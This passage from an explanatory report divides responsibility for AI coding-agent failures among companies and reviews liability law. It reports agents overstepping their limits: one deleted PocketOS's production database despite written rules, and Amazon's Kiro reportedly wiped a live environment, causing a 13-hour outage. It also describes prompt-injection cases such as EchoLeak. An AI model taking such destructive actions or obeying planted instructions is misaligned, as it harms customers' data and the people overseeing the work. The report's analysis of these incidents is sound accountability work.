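A model update could also make the results out of date overnight, because it can change an agent's behaviour while the customer's settings stay the same. The change may be an improvement, as GitGuardian thought it was for leaked secrets in Claude Code's commits, but even thousands of clean tests on an old model are weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

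Under the Alliance's guidelines, customers should review new model versions and have a way to roll back. They can do both only if the vendor announces the change and keeps the old version available for a while. If vendors gave advance notice, as AWS did before it changed its storage default, customers would regain some of the stability they had in the cloud, though they would still have to repeat their tests.

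### Dividing the PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS deletion involved all four kinds of company. The table is one interpretation of how the Coalition's framework would divide the duties, and the Coalition has not ruled on the case.

| Company | Role in the framework | Relevant duty | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deploying organisation | Control access and set the agent's limits | A powerful token was in a file the agent could read |
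| Cursor | Application developer and agent-platform provider | Put safeguards around the use of tools | Written rules did not stop the deletion |
| Anthropic | Model provider | Test the model and document its weaknesses | By its own account, the model guessed that only staging was affected |
| Railway | No exact match; closest to a platform provider | Supply controls that let customers limit access | The token was too broad, and the deletion took effect immediately |

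PocketOS had the most familiar duty, because customers have always been responsible for their keys. It could have kept the token away from the agent. But according to Crane, Railway did not warn users how much the token could do, so PocketOS had less reason to treat a token for managing domains as dangerous.

Cursor's share of the responsibility depends on the agent's level of autonomy. The agent apparently made the call without a person approving it, which suggests that a person was at most supervising. At that level, the framework requires the application developer to enforce the agent's limits, and a written rule that the model can break does not meet that requirement. If PocketOS had turned off an approval step, it would bear more of the blame for the missing check.

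The case against Anthropic is narrower. A model provider has to test its models for safety, but it cannot promise that a model will never guess wrong. Its failure would be more serious if it knew the model often broke such rules but did not tell customers.

Railway is the hardest company to place. The framework's platform providers host or run AI models, but Railway hosted the database that the agent deleted. None of the framework's eight roles clearly covers a company whose service an agent acts on. The Alliance's list fits better because it includes ordinary cloud providers.

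That gap matters because Railway also made the most useful fix. Its 48-hour delay protects customers from a mistaken deletion by any agent, whatever its model or instructions. A company that used the Coalition's framework to review only its AI suppliers could overlook the supplier best placed to limit the damage.

### The dispute over Kiro

Amazon itself filled several of these roles when an AWS service failed in December 2025, yet people still disagreed about the cause. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, Financial Times, February 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate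 a customer-facing system* adds that several employees confirmed a second incident.

Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. It called the report of a second event "entirely false". The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* quotes an AWS spokesperson calling the event "brief", but Amazon did not give a duration or dispute the 13 hours in its published statement.

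Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but in this case it had its operator's permissions.

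Amazon's explanation is plausible. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, just as an engineer took down much of S3 with a mistyped command in 2017. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion whether a person or an agent attempted it.

But permissions only made the deletion possible. If the Financial Times account is right, the agent decided that wiping a live environment was the best way to make a change, where an engineer might have looked for a smaller fix. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon's claim that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" is its weakest, because it does not address the agent's reported decision.

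Neither account comes from a neutral source. The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees, some of whom doubted Amazon's push for AI coding tools. Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, set a goal of 80% weekly use among its staff.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production. This makes sense whichever account is right, because another person can catch a bad command from an engineer or an agent. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that neither should have that much access without review. Reviewers have to keep up, though. TechTarget cited a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

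If the Financial Times account is right, the outage is a changed repeat, because an excessive role was enough to allow it and a standard control would have stopped it, but an agent did the damage. Amazon's explanation of "user error" would matter more if an outside company had used Kiro this way, because it would have made the customer responsible for the whole failure. Under the Coalition's framework, the customer would be responsible for the excessive role, but whoever designed the agent would be responsible for the two-person check that stopped protecting production when the operator's permissions were too broad.

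### Disclaimers about prompt injection

Vendors often warn customers that an agent may follow planted instructions, and leave them to decide whether to accept the risk. In 2025 Microsoft warned that hidden text in documents could redirect the new agents in Windows, and advised people to turn the agents on only if they understood the security implications. OpenAI wrote that December that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

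Vendors have good reasons to give such warnings. No vendor knows how to prevent every injection, so a promise to do so would be false. The customer also decides what the agent can read and do, which largely determines how much harm an injection can cause. A vendor that had to pay for every successful attack might remove useful tools or make the agent ask for approval constantly. Under the Coalition's framework, model providers are also responsible for documenting known weaknesses.

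A warning helps less when the customer cannot act on it. Copilot users could not have corrected the list of approved sites that EchoLeak exploited, just as Capital One could not redesign Amazon's metadata service. Vendors can also greatly reduce the risk on their own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Some injections also begin with an ordinary mistake by the vendor. In 2025, according to TechTarget, someone put a malicious prompt into an extension for Amazon Q, another AWS coding assistant. AWS traced this to an "inappropriately scoped GitHub token" in its own project. Vendors cannot prevent every injection, but that does not excuse giving a token too many permissions.

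A vendor that has fixed known routes of attack, published its test results and supplied controls outside the model could fairly leave the remaining risk to customers. Some vendors already accept more responsibility than that. AWS, for example, lists the AI models and testing agents among the things it protects in its Security Agent, which tests customers' systems for weaknesses. But according to the Coalition, AWS had not published a general division of responsibility for AI by May 2026.

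### Who pays

SiliconANGLE distinguishes responsibility for carrying out a task, accountability for the result, and liability for the cost. The two frameworks mainly assign responsibility and accountability. Contracts and courts decide liability, and little law yet deals specifically with agents.

In one early case, Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The case suggests that a company cannot avoid a claim by calling its software a separate entity, but a small-claims ruling on bad advice does not settle who pays when an agent deletes a database.

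California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies a similar principle. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's share of the fault. If this law applied to a lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion, the four companies could still blame one another, but they could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

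The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for consumers. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

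Several of its rules address the difficulties that agents create for the cloud's shared responsibility model. If an AI model and the product built on it are both defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can divide the cost later. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses, which would help customers who cannot inspect the model. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, so customers would have some protection if the model's behaviour changes.

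Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, and a warning alone does not make a defective product safe. It is still uncertain whether a court would call an agent defective for following planted text. The test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a vendor could argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfect resistance to injection. The vendor would have more trouble arguing that the weakness was undiscoverable, since vendors already warn about it.

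But most of the agent incidents described so far would fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or destroyed or corrupted data. Property used only for work and data used for professional purposes do not count. A person whose agent permanently deleted family photographs might have a claim, but PocketOS would not, even if it were in Europe. A leak such as EchoLeak would normally fall under data protection law instead. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could rule out a claim against the volunteers behind a self-hosted assistant.

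The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so businesses that lose data or income still depend mainly on national law and their contracts. Many standard software contracts cap the vendor's liability, often at an amount linked to what the customer paid, which may be far less than a production database is worth. The Alliance tells auditors to check whether a customer's contracts with AI vendors have clear liability terms. A customer in PocketOS's position would also need to check its hosting contract, because the company that stores its data may not be an AI vendor.
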